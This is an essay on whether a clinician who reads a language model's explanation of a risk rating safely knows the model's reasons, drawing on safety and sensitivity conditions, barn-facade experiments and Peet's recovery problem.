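# Whether a user who reads a model's explanation correctly knows how the model reasoned

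## What the user believes, and what it means for that belief to be safe

Large language models can state in ordinary language why they gave an answer, and researchers call such a statement a self-explanation. People read self-explanations to decide whether to trust an answer, to look for mistakes, or to find out what the model took into account. A reader with this last purpose forms a belief about how the model reached its answer, and that belief may be true only by luck. Philosophers who study knowledge call a belief safe when it could not easily have been false, a sense unrelated to harm or AI safety. The question is whether a reader who correctly understands a self-explanation, and believes it, ends up with a safe belief about the model's reasoning.

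Here is an invented example. A clinician uses a model that sorts patients by risk. For one patient the model returns a low rating and the sentence "I rated this patient low risk because the relevant test results are normal". The clinician understands the sentence correctly and believes it because the model wrote it, with no further check (call this face-value acceptance). The sentence also happens to be accurate: the normal results did produce the low rating. She may now believe three different things:

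- that the rating is right, so the patient really is at low risk;
- that the model gave normal test results as its reason;
- that normal test results were in fact the model's reason.

The belief at issue is the clinician's belief about why the model gave its rating, which can be right or wrong whether or not she is right about the patient. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that a model can make a wrong prediction and still explain correctly how it got there. A model can also give the right rating for reasons that appear nowhere in its explanation. So if the patient stays well, the clinician has learned something about the rating but almost nothing about why the model gave it. Rereading the explanation won't help her either, because it only confirms what the model wrote.

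The reasons matter to her because she can use them to judge when to distrust the rating. A new abnormal test result should change a rating based on the test results, but if the model relied on the patient's age, the rating may stay low whatever the tests show.

### What kind of text she is reading

Several kinds of text can look like a model's reasons. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer, and it reads like the steps that led to it. Some products show a summary of the chain of thought instead. The clinician's sentence is an explanation the model wrote after its answer.

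Users of the leading commercial models mostly do not see the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, the reasoning text that developers can retrieve is always a summary written by a different model. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no such text by default. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of its hosted models, and users get only a summary, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Google offers "thought summaries", which it describes as synthesized versions of the raw text. An exception is gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the original chain of thought. The reader of a summary therefore relies on the summary to match the chain of thought, and on the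 chain of thought to match whatever drove the answer.

Even a raw chain of thought may be closer to scratch paper than to a message for a reader. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites an argument by Levy and colleagues that it is best considered an "externalized computational state". It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

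Explanations written after the answer can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that the model used both ordinary addition and something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, but didn't mention the lookup table.

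That explanation was plausible without being faithful. A plausible explanation sounds right to a human reader. A faithful one correctly states the factors that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements:

- Each stated step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, which rules out reasons that the model made up to fit an answer it already had.
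- The explanation must leave out no critical factor.
- The reasoning should be sound, though they soften this demand, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

They do not ask for a record of every internal computation. An explanation may simplify as long as it gets the important causes right.

The clinician is well placed to judge whether an explanation is medically plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning behind terminology that would convince a layperson. But normal test results are a sound medical reason for a low rating even if the model ignored them, so she can't tell from her medical knowledge whether the model used them. Researchers in medical AI run the same risk. Among 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, Barez and colleagues found 35 on medical AI, and 14 of those based their methods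 or safety arguments on the assumption that the chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation.

### Why a true and reasonable belief can fall short of knowledge

On one well-known account, knowledge is justified true belief: a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reason to believe it. But a justified belief can be true by luck, as in an example Bertrand Russell described in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and concludes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true, and looking at a clock is a good reason for it, yet this person does not know what time it is. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper made them famous. Few philosophers now think justified true belief is enough for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia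 of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001).

The clinician's belief about the model may be true only by luck, like the belief of Russell's observer, who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Suppose the model attaches its sentence about normal test results to nearly every low rating, whatever produced the rating, and this patient is one of the few for whom the sentence is accurate. The clinician would see nothing different on her screen. Her belief would be true, and reasonable if she had no cause for suspicion. Russell and Gettier were not writing about machines that explain themselves, so this comparison and every application of safety to the clinician below are inferences from their cases.

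### Safety and sensitivity

On one account, the person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time because her belief isn't safe. Defenders of this account share the idea that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*. If Russell's observer had looked a few minutes earlier or later, the same clock would have misled her.

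To make this precise, call a situation that could easily have come about in place of the actual one a close case, and call the way a person formed her belief her method. Then:

**S's belief that p, formed by method M, is safe if and only if, in the close cases where S believes p by M, p is true.**

Write C for the set of close cases and B(M, p) for "S believes p by method M". The condition becomes:

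*for every case w in C: if B(M, p) holds in w, then p holds in w.*

For the clinician, p is "normal test results were the model's reason for the rating", and M is reading the explanation and accepting it at face value. Close cases in which she never reads the explanation do not count against her, because she does not form the belief in them. Cases in which she learns about the model in some other way do not count either. Safety depends on facts outside her mind, so her belief can be safe without her realizing it, and her confidence does not make it safe.

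Defenders of the safety condition disagree about how strict it should be. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no false belief in any close case. Duncan Pritchard allows none in the closest cases but a few in slightly less close ones. The difference matters when a model's explanations are nearly always accurate.

Safety replaced an older condition, sensitivity, which Robert Nozick defended in 1981. **S's belief that p, formed by method M, is sensitive if and only if, were p false, S would not believe p by M.** The two conditions are not equivalent, although sensitivity can look like safety reversed. A statement about what would have happened can be true when its contrapositive is false. In an example the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from David Lewis, it may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed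 away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he might have gone precisely because she was absent.

A belief can therefore meet one condition without meeting the other. Sensitivity depends on the nearest case in which p is false, however remote, while safety depends only on close cases. Suppose the model rates patients by their test results in every close case, but would produce the same sentence in the nearest case where it does not, which is remote. The clinician's belief is then safe but not sensitive. In Alvin Goldman's example of the reverse, Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to read her temperature of 38°C correctly. In the nearest case where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But in another close case she reads the thermometer and gets a false result, so her belief is not safe.

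Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the usual objection, which is that the requirement implies a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. His belief that he is not the victim is insensitive because he would still hold it if he were.

Juan Comesaña argues against the claim that knowledge requires safety with the following case. Judy stands at a crossroads and directs every guest to the party at Andy's house. If she sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then have the party moved. One guest nearly comes disguised as Michael, but decides against it at the last moment and follows Judy's directions to the right house. Comesaña thinks this guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong. The chapter *Safety*,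 in the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, argues that the cases in which the guest wears the disguise are no longer close once he has decided against it. The definition of safety does not settle the dispute because it does not specify which cases count as close.

In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) objects more radically that safe beliefs are not worth wanting. Piller argues that people who care about truth want the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and have no special wish for their current belief to stay true in nearby situations. On this view, being able to tell the relevant possibilities apart protects them from error. The clinician would therefore need to distinguish ratings that rest on test results from ratings that rest on something else. That is a different standard, but to meet it she would need much the same information about how the model's explanations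 vary with its actual reasons.

### Misreading and inaccuracy

The clinician got two things right when she formed her belief about the model from the sentence, and she could easily have got either one wrong.

She could have misread the explanation, because it does not list the "relevant" test results. In a close case, she takes the phrase to mean only this morning's blood tests when it also covers a heart tracing from last week, so she forms a false belief about what the model weighed. She may not have enough evidence to tell which reading is correct, a difficulty known as the recovery problem.

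She could also understand an explanation correctly and still form a false belief, because the explanation is inaccurate. In another close case, the remark "probably nothing serious" in the referral letter lowers the rating, but the model still writes that the test results are normal. She then wrongly believes that the test results explain the lower rating.

These two errors need different remedies. Clearer wording would help prevent misreading but wouldn't fix a model that misreports its reasons, and a more faithful model could still write ambiguous sentences. The errors can also cancel out if the user misreads an inaccurate explanation and happens to arrive at the truth. In the actual case neither error occurred, but that only shows that her belief is true, not that it is safe.

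### Counterfactual tests

An explanation's wording does not show whether it is inaccurate, so researchers test it by intervening. A counterfactual test changes an input and checks whether the model's answer changes as its explanation implies. For the clinician's patient, a researcher would replace the normal test results with abnormal ones, keep the rest of the record the same and run the model again. If the rating stays low, the normal results probably did not cause the low rating. If it rises, the results made a difference, though the patient's age may have mattered as much. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) applies similar logic to chains of thought. If targeted changes do not affect the answer, the text is weak evidence about the computation behind it. If they reliably change the answer, a connection between the text and the computation is more believable.

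These tests are hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and that removing a comma can change the output. Models may also rely on what they learned in training. Some still predicted the sentiment of a text after researchers had deleted every word that expressed it. Barez and colleagues describe a further problem with editing the chain of thought. The altered text may be unlike anything the model would write, in which case a changed answer reflects the oddity of the text rather than the importance of the missing step. A careful tester of the clinician's model would at least run each version many times and also try changes that should make no difference.

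A counterfactual test also covers less than safety does. It changes the model's input and checks whether the answer changes. The clinician's belief is safe only if it would still be true if the situation had been slightly different, including what the model wrote and how she understood it. A good result on the counterfactual test for this patient supports her belief that the model based its answer on the normal test results. It doesn't show how easily the model could have written something false, or how easily she could have misunderstood what it wrote.

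## Stating the belief and choosing which close cases count

Whether the clinician's belief is safe depends on both the model and how the person judging the case sets up the question. That person has to decide how to describe the clinician's method, whether to test only the belief she formed or also similar beliefs she might have formed instead, and whether one false belief in a close case is enough to make her belief unsafe. Philosophers worked out these options for ordinary perception and human informants, so applying them to the clinician is again an inference.

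The user's belief also needs a fixed wording. Suppose the model rates patients' risk of heart disease, and she believes that *normal test results were the model's reason for rating this patient low risk*. A misleading explanation of another patient's rating can't make that belief false, so it matters only if whoever is judging whether she knows decides to test similar beliefs too.

### How to describe her method

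One could accurately describe the clinician's method as reading explanations, reading this model's explanations of heart-risk ratings, or reading this one explanation. The broadest description includes close cases where she reads the output of a quite different model, while the narrowest leaves hardly anything to test. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right level of detail the generality problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson accepts that this problem applies to safety.

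Nozick's view supports describing methods broadly. He held that two methods differ only if the person using them could notice the difference. On his view, a clinician who reads the same sentence on identical screens uses the same method whichever of two models wrote it.

Williamson describes methods much more narrowly, and he allows two methods to differ because of facts that the person can't detect. Suppose one woman always wears her wedding ring and another often leaves hers off. For Williamson, concluding from the ring that the first woman is married is a different method from concluding it about the second, even if the observer knows nothing of their habits. He has a good reason to describe methods this narrowly. Someone who sees a pencil on the desk in front of her knows that it is there, although she would only be guessing from the far end of a long room. If "looking at the pencil"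 were a single method, her bad guesses from a distance would count against what she sees up close. Pritchard adds that people can be wrong about which method they are using, so their own opinion shouldn't settle it.

A description can also be too narrow. If "reading this one explanation" means reading this text with the history it actually had, the text is equally accurate in every close case, and only a misreading could make her belief false. In the same way, Russell's observer could have a safe belief about the time, because "reading this clock at noon" always gives the observer the right answer. A useful description has to leave open whether the belief is true. "Reading this model's explanations of heart-risk ratings" leaves this open, and someone could write it down before finding out whether the sentence was accurate.

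### The same belief or neighbouring ones

Sosa's test covers only the belief the person actually holds. In a 1999 formulation that Mark McBride quotes in his chapter *Safety*, a belief is safe if and only if "S would not believe that p without it being so that p". Williamson's condition is wider, since it requires that "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". In a later version of Williamson's condition, which Piller quotes, someone who knows p on basis b must also be right in every close case where she believes "a proposition p* close to p on a basis close to b".

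Pritchard's 2008 definition tests only the proposition believed. A belief in p is safe if "in most nearby possible worlds in which S believes p, p is true", where S is the believer and a possible world is a complete way things could have been. He later added that p must be true in all the very closest of these worlds, and that S must form the belief in the same way. For mathematics, he would extend the test to other propositions that the same method might have led S to believe.

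In the notation of the previous section, with C for the close cases and B(M, q) for "S believes q by method M", the wider test is:

*for every case w in C and every proposition q close to p: if B(M, q) holds in w, then q holds in w.*

Sosa's narrower test can be too easy to pass when the belief is mathematical. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two equations to believe, and ends up believing that 42 × 17 = 714. That equation is true in every possible case, so she could not have believed it falsely, and her lucky guess passes. It fails the wider test because she could easily have believed the other equation, which is false.

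The clinician's belief can pass Sosa's test just as easily. Suppose this patient's test results are so clearly normal that they drive the rating in every close case. But the model's explanations are erratic, and it could easily have given the patient's age as the reason. The clinician would have believed that too. Her actual belief, that the test results drove the rating, is true in every close case where she holds it. It is therefore safe on Sosa's test but unsafe on the wider test, because the same reading habit could easily have given her a false belief about age.

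The wider test can also be too strict. Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, objects that a method may have only one possible result, which leaves no neighbouring beliefs to examine. He also points out that a precise belief can be unsafe while a similar, looser one is safe. Someone who can't judge a tree's height to the inch may still see that it is taller than a house, and her poor guesses in inches shouldn't count against that belief. For the clinician, the sensible neighbouring beliefs are other answers to the question she is asking, such as "age was the reason", and answers to the same question about similar patients.

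### Every close case or nearly every one

Williamson defends his requirement that there be no false beliefs in close cases by appealing to the everyday meaning of "safe". A man who was shot was not safe from being shot, however small the risk was. If someone was safe from being shot by each of his enemies, and by anyone else, then he was safe from being shot. This inference would fail if "safe" meant "at small risk", because many small risks can add up to a large one.

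Pritchard tolerates a few errors in the less close cases because he starts from luck, which comes in degrees. Someone a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone missed by a metre. Pritchard also compares two grounds for believing that a lottery ticket has lost, the long odds and the result printed in a newspaper. Most people would say that the owner knows only after reading the newspaper, yet newspapers print wrong results more often than a given ticket wins. On Pritchard's account, a win is still the closer possibility, because it only requires a few balls to fall differently, while a misprint has to get past several editors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about this, since a glitch in the typesetting machine may be a smaller change than seven balls landing in the right places.

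If a rare software fault could easily have attached another patient's explanation to this patient's rating, the clinician's belief is unsafe under Williamson's condition. Under Pritchard's, it matters how much would have had to go wrong for that to happen, which an accuracy rate alone doesn't show.

### Barn facades

Alvin Goldman published the best-known test case in 1976 and credited the idea to Carl Ginet. A man driving through the countryside sees a barn in plain view and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but he doesn't know that all the other "barns" nearby are fakes. Many philosophers think he doesn't know that he sees a barn, because he could easily have looked at a fake instead (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014, *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments*).

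The wording of his belief matters. If he believes "there is a barn in the field", he could easily have believed it falsely while looking at a facade. If he believes "that is a barn", his belief is about this particular building, which could hardly have been anything else. The second belief passes Sosa's test but fails the wider tests, because he could easily have pointed at a facade and formed a similar belief that was false.

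The clinician can be in a similar position. Suppose her hospital runs two heart-risk models, A and B, whose results appear on the same screen, and a scheduler sends each record to whichever model is free. Model A's explanations are accurate in every close case. Model B relies mostly on age, but its explanation for nearly every low rating is that the test results are normal. This patient's record went to model A but could as easily have gone to model B.

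Whether her belief is safe can depend on how her method is described, even when the patient, the model and the sentence stay the same. Suppose her method is reading the explanations on the hospital's screen. In a close case, model B rates the patient low because of age and writes the same sentence. She would then wrongly believe that test results were the reason, so her actual belief is unsafe. If her method is instead reading model A's explanations of heart-risk ratings, her belief is safe, because the case with model B involves a different method and no longer counts.

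The broader description seems right for this hospital because the scheduler's choice is part of how she came to her belief, and leaving it out would hide what could easily have gone wrong. If the scheduler always sent heart patients to model A, model B would matter no more than fake barns in another country, and the narrower description would be fair.

If there is only one model, the clinician is less like the man in the car. His eyes work well and his risk of error comes from his surroundings, whereas hers may come from the source she relies on. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, draws this distinction while applying safety to the belief that a model's output is correct. His example is a model that detects Covid from chest x-rays but relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. He argues that a stopped clock is bad luck in the surroundings, but a model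 that uses the wrong features makes luck part of how its users form beliefs. A single model that often misstates its reasons would likewise make luck part of how the clinician forms beliefs about its reasoning.

### Whether people deny knowledge in such cases

The barn case supports a safety requirement only if the man lacks knowledge, and most people outside philosophy seem to think he has it. Colaço and colleagues recruited 234 people in public places, including some in New Jersey and New York. Each read about Gerald, who is driving with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the houses and the townspeople have replaced them with facades. Gerald points out a cow and a house, and both are real. Some participants rated whether he knew he saw a cow, and others whether he knew he saw a house, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The story also varied in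 whether Gerald had already passed many facades or none. The researchers dropped everyone who failed either of two comprehension questions, which left 169 people.

| Mean rating of Gerald's knowledge | Cow | House |
|---|---|---|
| He has passed no facades yet | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| He has passed many facades | 5.19 | 4.51 |

Participants were less willing to credit Gerald with knowledge in the house case than in the cow case, but every average rating was above the midpoint of 3. The difference was statistically significant only in the version without earlier facades. Age seemed to matter, since participants over 30 gave the house case an average of 3.64, compared with 4.89 among younger participants.

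In *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021) did not replicate the age difference. They put the story to people online and analyzed 395 responses, leaving out anyone who had a philosophy degree or had heard of Gettier cases. Of these respondents, 65.8% thought Gerald knew he had seen a house, and women were more likely than men to say he knew (72.2% against 59.8%). Adding a picture of the scene improved comprehension but didn't change people's answers. They also note that professional philosophers disagree about the barn case.

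People distinguish lucky true beliefs from ordinary knowledge when researchers use a wider range of stories. Hall, Schmidt, Wagge and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated an experiment from Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw's *Knowledge and luck* (2014) across many laboratories and cultures. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to say that a character knew something in standard cases than in Gettier-type cases, where the belief is true by luck, and the size of this difference varied by story.

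These experiments weaken the barn case as evidence that knowledge requires safety. They have less bearing on whether a belief is safe, because the participants judged whether Gerald knew, not whether he could easily have been wrong. At the hospital with two models, the clinician could easily have been wrong even if most people would say that she knows.

### Objections to requiring safety

Some philosophers argue that people can know things they could easily have been wrong about. In Comesaña's example, Judy gives a guest directions to a party. Her directions are trustworthy only if the guest doesn't look like Michael, and he nearly came disguised as Michael. He seems to know where the party is, although the directions could easily have misled him. Sosa's revised condition of 2002 allows knowledge from a sign that is trustworthy only in certain circumstances, if the person takes those circumstances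 into account. The guest never considers whether he looks like Michael, so on the revised condition he still doesn't know where the party is.

McBride therefore amends the condition so that the guest needn't be aware of the circumstance, as long as it is safe, meaning that it holds and, given how it came about, would hold in all close cases. The circumstance can't be that the party is where Judy says it is, or anything that implies this. The guest had firmly decided against the disguise, so his not looking like Michael was safe, and he knows where the party is. It would not have been safe if he had tossed a coin to decide. McBride thinks we would then be more reluctant to say that he knows, but Comesaña disagrees. *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) argues that the party case never refuted Sosa's revised condition, but that neither version is enough to make a true belief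 knowledge.

McBride's amendment helps in judging the clinician's case. Suppose the model's explanations are accurate only when the referral letter contains no remark such as "probably nothing serious". If the hospital deletes such remarks before the model receives the letter, their absence is safe, and she can rely on it without knowing about it. If this letter merely happened not to contain one, her belief is still unsafe.

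In Christoph Kelp's counterexample, Russell comes downstairs at 8:22 and reads the correct time from his working grandfather clock. A demon wants him to believe that it is 8:22, whatever the time is, and would have stopped the clock at 8:22 if Russell had come down a little earlier or later. Because Russell comes down at 8:22, the demon doesn't interfere. Russell seems to know the time, even though he could easily have been wrong.

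Defenders of safety can reply that Russell's method was reading a *working* clock, so the cases in which the demon stops it don't count. But then the man among the facades could claim that his method was looking at real barns. To block that, defenders can count the fact that an instrument works as part of the method, but not facts about the thing the belief is about. This distinction is hard to apply to the clinician, because her belief is about the same model that writes the explanation. If her method were "reading the explanations of a model that reports its reasons accurately", the method would by definition guarantee that her belief was true.

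Piller's objection doesn't depend on a counterexample. He argues that people should want to be safe from error themselves, which is different from having one particular belief that is safely true. He imagines waking on his wedding day and seeing from his watch that it is ten to nine, ten minutes before the wedding starts. He badly wants to know the time and shouts to a passer-by to check, but he doesn't want his belief to be true, let alone true in a range of similar situations. Piller compares an interest in truth with an interest in comfortable shoes, since people look for shoes to fit their feet, not feet to fit their shoes.

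Piller argues that the late bridegroom wants to know *what time it is*, which doesn't commit him to wanting any particular answer. This answers the reply that he doesn't want his belief to be knowledge either, since then it would really be ten to nine. A better reply is to test neighbouring beliefs, including those about other times he might have read from his watch. This comes close to asking whether he would have got the time right whatever it was. Similarly, the clinician has no stake in the test results having been the reason and only wants to find out what the reason was, so her case calls for the wider test.

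Even the wider safety test ignores close cases in which a person forms no belief, while Piller also wants her to believe the truth in them. If the model often gave a rating with no explanation, the clinician's beliefs about its reasons could all be safe even though, for many patients, she had no idea what those reasons were.

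## Listing the readings an explanation leaves open

The clinician understood the sentence "I rated this patient low risk because the relevant test results are normal". To find out whether she could easily have misunderstood it, someone has to list the other ways she could have read it. The word "relevant" is obviously ambiguous, because the patient's record may contain a heart tracing, a dozen blood tests and a knee scan, and the sentence does not identify which results mattered.

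Philosophers study this kind of difficulty as part of testimony, which means gaining knowledge from what other people say. Most assume that a speaker has told a hearer some particular thing and ask when the hearer may believe it. Peet (2016), in *Testimony and the Epistemic Uncertainty of Interpretation*, asks what happens when the hearer can't tell exactly what the speaker told her. He writes about people, so applying his argument to a model's explanation is an inference.

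### The recovery problem

Many words depend on the situation for their content. "I" is easy to interpret because it refers to whoever is speaking. "She" is a little harder, but it could usually refer to only a few people. "Every beer is in the fridge" is much harder because the hearer has to work out which beers "every" covers. At a party, it could reasonably mean every beer for the party or every beer the speaker is free to offer.

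Peet's recovery problem develops from such sentences in four steps:

1. Fine details of the situation, such as small differences in what the speaker has in mind, settle which limit is correct.
2. The hearer's evidence is too coarse to reveal those details. She interprets quickly, and she can't observe the speaker's intentions directly.
3. Several readings therefore remain possible for all she knows. These are the candidate readings, and she usually settles on one without noticing the others.
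4. The speaker doesn't notice them either. He speaks because he knows one particular thing, and gives little thought to what else his words might suggest.

In Peet's main example, Sally is at Matt's house. She says that she is hungry and asks if there is any food. Matt replies that there isn't any and suggests ordering a pizza. He could mean any of the following:

- there is no food belonging to Matt;
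- there is no food belonging to Matt or his housemate Tom;
- there is no food that Matt is willing to share;
- there is no food that meets these conditions and that Sally likes.

Sally hears the same words whichever of these Matt has in mind. The word "relevant", which the clinician's model also used, doesn't clarify which food he means. As Peet points out, it is unclear whether food that Sally dislikes is relevant.

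Sally may still be fairly sure what Matt meant. Peet (2024) argues in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability* that a hearer can have good reason to be highly confident about a speaker's meaning without being in a position to know it. He compares the hearer to the owner of a lottery ticket, who can be almost certain that the ticket will lose but still not know it.

Peet says that Sally may believe "there is no food belonging to Matt or Tom" even though she never thinks it in so many words. If she would be surprised to find her favourite food in the fridge with Tom's name on it, she took Matt's answer to cover Tom's food. Surprise can also show how the clinician understood the model. If she would be surprised to learn that the patient's age had also lowered the rating, she took the test results to be the whole reason.

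People rarely notice small misunderstandings of this kind. Matt and Sally order a pizza whichever reading she chose, and the clinician may send the patient home whichever tests she thinks the model used. Speakers also overestimate how often listeners understand them. Peet cites a 2002 experiment by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly in which people who spoke ambiguous sentences made this mistake even when they knew about the ambiguity.

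### Goldberg's argument and Peet's correction

Sanford Goldberg argued in 2007 that a hearer who understands a speaker by an unreliable process doesn't gain knowledge, even if she understands correctly. Suppose a speaker tells her that p, and she correctly takes him to have said p. Because the process is unreliable, there are close cases in which he says something else and she still takes him to have said p. Goldberg reasons that p will be false in some of these cases, as long as p could have been false. She would still believe p in those cases, so she is right only by luck.

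Peet objects to the step from "p could have been false" to "p is false in some close case". In the notation used earlier, Goldberg's premises establish only that:

*there is a case w in C in which the speaker says r and B(M, p) holds.*

For the hearer's belief to be unsafe, something more must be true:

*there is a case w in C in which B(M, p) holds and p is false.*

The misunderstanding could be harmless. Perhaps p and r are true in exactly the same cases, or differ only in remote ones. Or the speaker may realize that the hearer could take him to mean p, but not mind because he knows p is also true.

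Two later examples show how a hearer can gain knowledge from words she understands differently than the speaker does. In the first, from Peet's *Knowledge-Yielding Communication*, Branden tells Emily that Michael Jordan is tall. Branden counts people as tall if they are over 1.8 metres, and Emily's threshold is very slightly lower. Jordan is 1.98 metres tall, so Emily's belief could not easily have been false.

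The other example involves a larger misunderstanding. Sam and Marie have bought beer for a party, and some guests have brought their own. Sam arrives late and asks if any beer is left. Marie says no, meaning the beer that she and Sam bought, but he takes her to mean all the beer at the party. The guests' beer has run out too. Molly, a guest who is listening, knows this and would have corrected Marie if any had remained. Peet thinks that Sam knows there is no beer left at the party, but that he wouldn't have known it without Molly there. A clinician who reads an explanation alone has nobody to correct her if she draws a false conclusion from it.

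### Three ways to end up with a true belief

A hearer who faces several possible readings, some true and some false, can reach the truth by happening to pick a true one. Suppose that Matt has no food but Tom does, and Tom shares it freely. Matt answers Sally without thinking of Tom. If Sally takes Matt to be talking only about his own food, she is right, but she could easily have thought that he meant Tom's food too and wrongly concluded that neither of them had any. Peet compares her to someone pulling propositions out of a hat that contains both true and false ones.

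This verdict depends on which safety test one uses. Matt knows whether he has food, so Sally's belief that he has none may be true in every close case where she holds it. If so, it passes Sosa's test, which covers only the belief she actually has. She could easily have formed a false belief about Tom instead, but that counts against her only on a wider test that includes similar beliefs. Peet quotes Sosa's narrower definition in his 2016 paper, but his later work uses the wider test, since a lucky answer to a sum would otherwise count as safe.

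Sally can also be right when every candidate reading is true but she believes something Matt did not rely on. Suppose there is no food in the house. Matt answers because he knows he has none, and Sally concludes that neither he nor Tom has any. Tom normally keeps food at home, so he could easily have had some that day. Matt would still have given the same answer, and Sally would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Her belief is unsafe even on Sosa's test. If Tom had moved out months ago and left nothing behind, the same misunderstanding would not have made her belief unsafe.

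Finally, Sally may take Matt's words exactly as he meant them. The clinician is in this position, and philosophers differ about what follows. Suda (2023), in *The Recovery Problem's Threat to Consent Testimony*, restates Peet's argument and concludes that Sally would still be right only by luck, because she could easily have picked an incorrect reading. But an example from Peet's *Testimonial Knowledge Without Knowledge of What is Said* shows that a belief can be safe even when another reading exists. A detective standing over a murder victim phones her colleague and says "the murderer is clearly insane". She could mean the murderer of this victim or the murderer they are investigating, and both detectives know that these are the same person. Her colleague correctly takes her to mean the murderer they are investigating. He can't rule out the other reading, so he doesn't know exactly what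 she said. Peet argues that he still knows that the murderer is insane, because his belief is safe.

Brian Loar described a contrasting case in 1976. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. A man is being interviewed on television, and Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen. Jones thinks that Smith means the man on the train. Unknown to both, it is the same man, so Jones has identified the right person. Loar held that Jones has still failed to understand Smith. Peet uses the case to argue that Jones doesn't come to know from Smith that the man is a stockbroker. If a dentist had been on television instead, Smith might have said "He is a dentist", and Jones would have falsely believed that the man on the train was a dentist. The detective's colleague would have been right on either reading, so he runs no such risk.

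A hearer who has understood a speaker correctly may still have an unsafe belief. Her belief fails both Sosa's test and the wider test if the speaker could easily have said the same words when her reading of them was false. If he could not, her belief passes Sosa's test, but it still fails the wider test if she could easily have formed a false belief by reading the same words differently.

| | She could not easily have taken another reading that was false | She could easily have taken another reading that was false |
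|---|---|---|
| **The same words could not easily have appeared when her reading was false** | Safe on both tests | Safe on Sosa's test, unsafe on the wider test |
| **The same words could easily have appeared when her reading was false** | Unsafe on both tests | Unsafe on both tests |

The table covers only beliefs she could form from this one sentence. The wider test also counts beliefs she might have formed from a different explanation, such as one that gave the patient's age as the reason.

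### Four readings of the clinician's sentence

One can list the readings for the clinician by finding each word or phrase that could cover more or less than it seems to, and asking what a sensible reader might take it to cover. "Relevant test results" has no stated limit, like "any food" in Matt's answer. "Because" can introduce the whole reason for something or only part of it. Here are four readings of her sentence, each with a fact about the model that would make that reading false.

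| Candidate reading | It would be false if, for example |
|---|---|
| The normal heart tests drove the rating | The patient's age drove it |
| Every normal test in the record drove the rating | The model ignored the liver tests |
| The tests the model weighed drove the rating, and nothing else did | A remark in the referral letter also lowered it |
| The rating would have been higher had any heart test been abnormal | High cholesterol would have made no difference |

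The belief that normal test results were the model's reason can be read in the same four ways. From here on, we assume the clinician correctly takes the sentence to mean that the normal heart tests drove the rating.

This reading is easy to confuse with the claim that the rating would have been higher if any heart test had been abnormal. If the patient is 25, the model may have based its rating on the heart tests but might still have given a low rating on age alone if one of them had been abnormal. A counterfactual test directly checks whether the rating would have been higher, but is weaker evidence about what produced the actual rating.

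The clinician can use her evidence to rule out some readings. Suda describes a reply to Peet in which Davies notes that Matt was answering a hungry guest, so Matt can't have meant that there was no food for the cat. Similarly, the clinician can rule out another patient's tests because the explanation is about this patient's rating. She can't rule out the kidney tests as easily, because kidney disease raises the risk of heart disease and the model may have used those tests.

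Peet's list for Matt ends with "etc.", and the clinician's list could go on too, but it needn't include every slight difference in wording. The detective's remark suggests that two readings can count as one if they are both true or both false in every close case. The list then needs to separate only readings that could easily have differed in truth.

The clinician can be right in the same three ways as Sally. Suppose the model relied mainly on the heart tracing and one blood test for heart damage, gave the patient's age a little weight, and ignored the liver tests and the cholesterol result. The clinician is then right that the heart tests drove the rating, and the other three readings are false. A colleague who reads the same sentence and concludes that only test results mattered is wrong, because age also had some weight.

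Suppose all four readings are true, but the clinician takes the sentence to mean that only test results mattered. The referral letter happened to contain no reassuring remark, but it easily could have. If such a remark had also lowered the rating, the model would have written the same sentence. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and she is in the same position as Sally when Tom happens to have no food.

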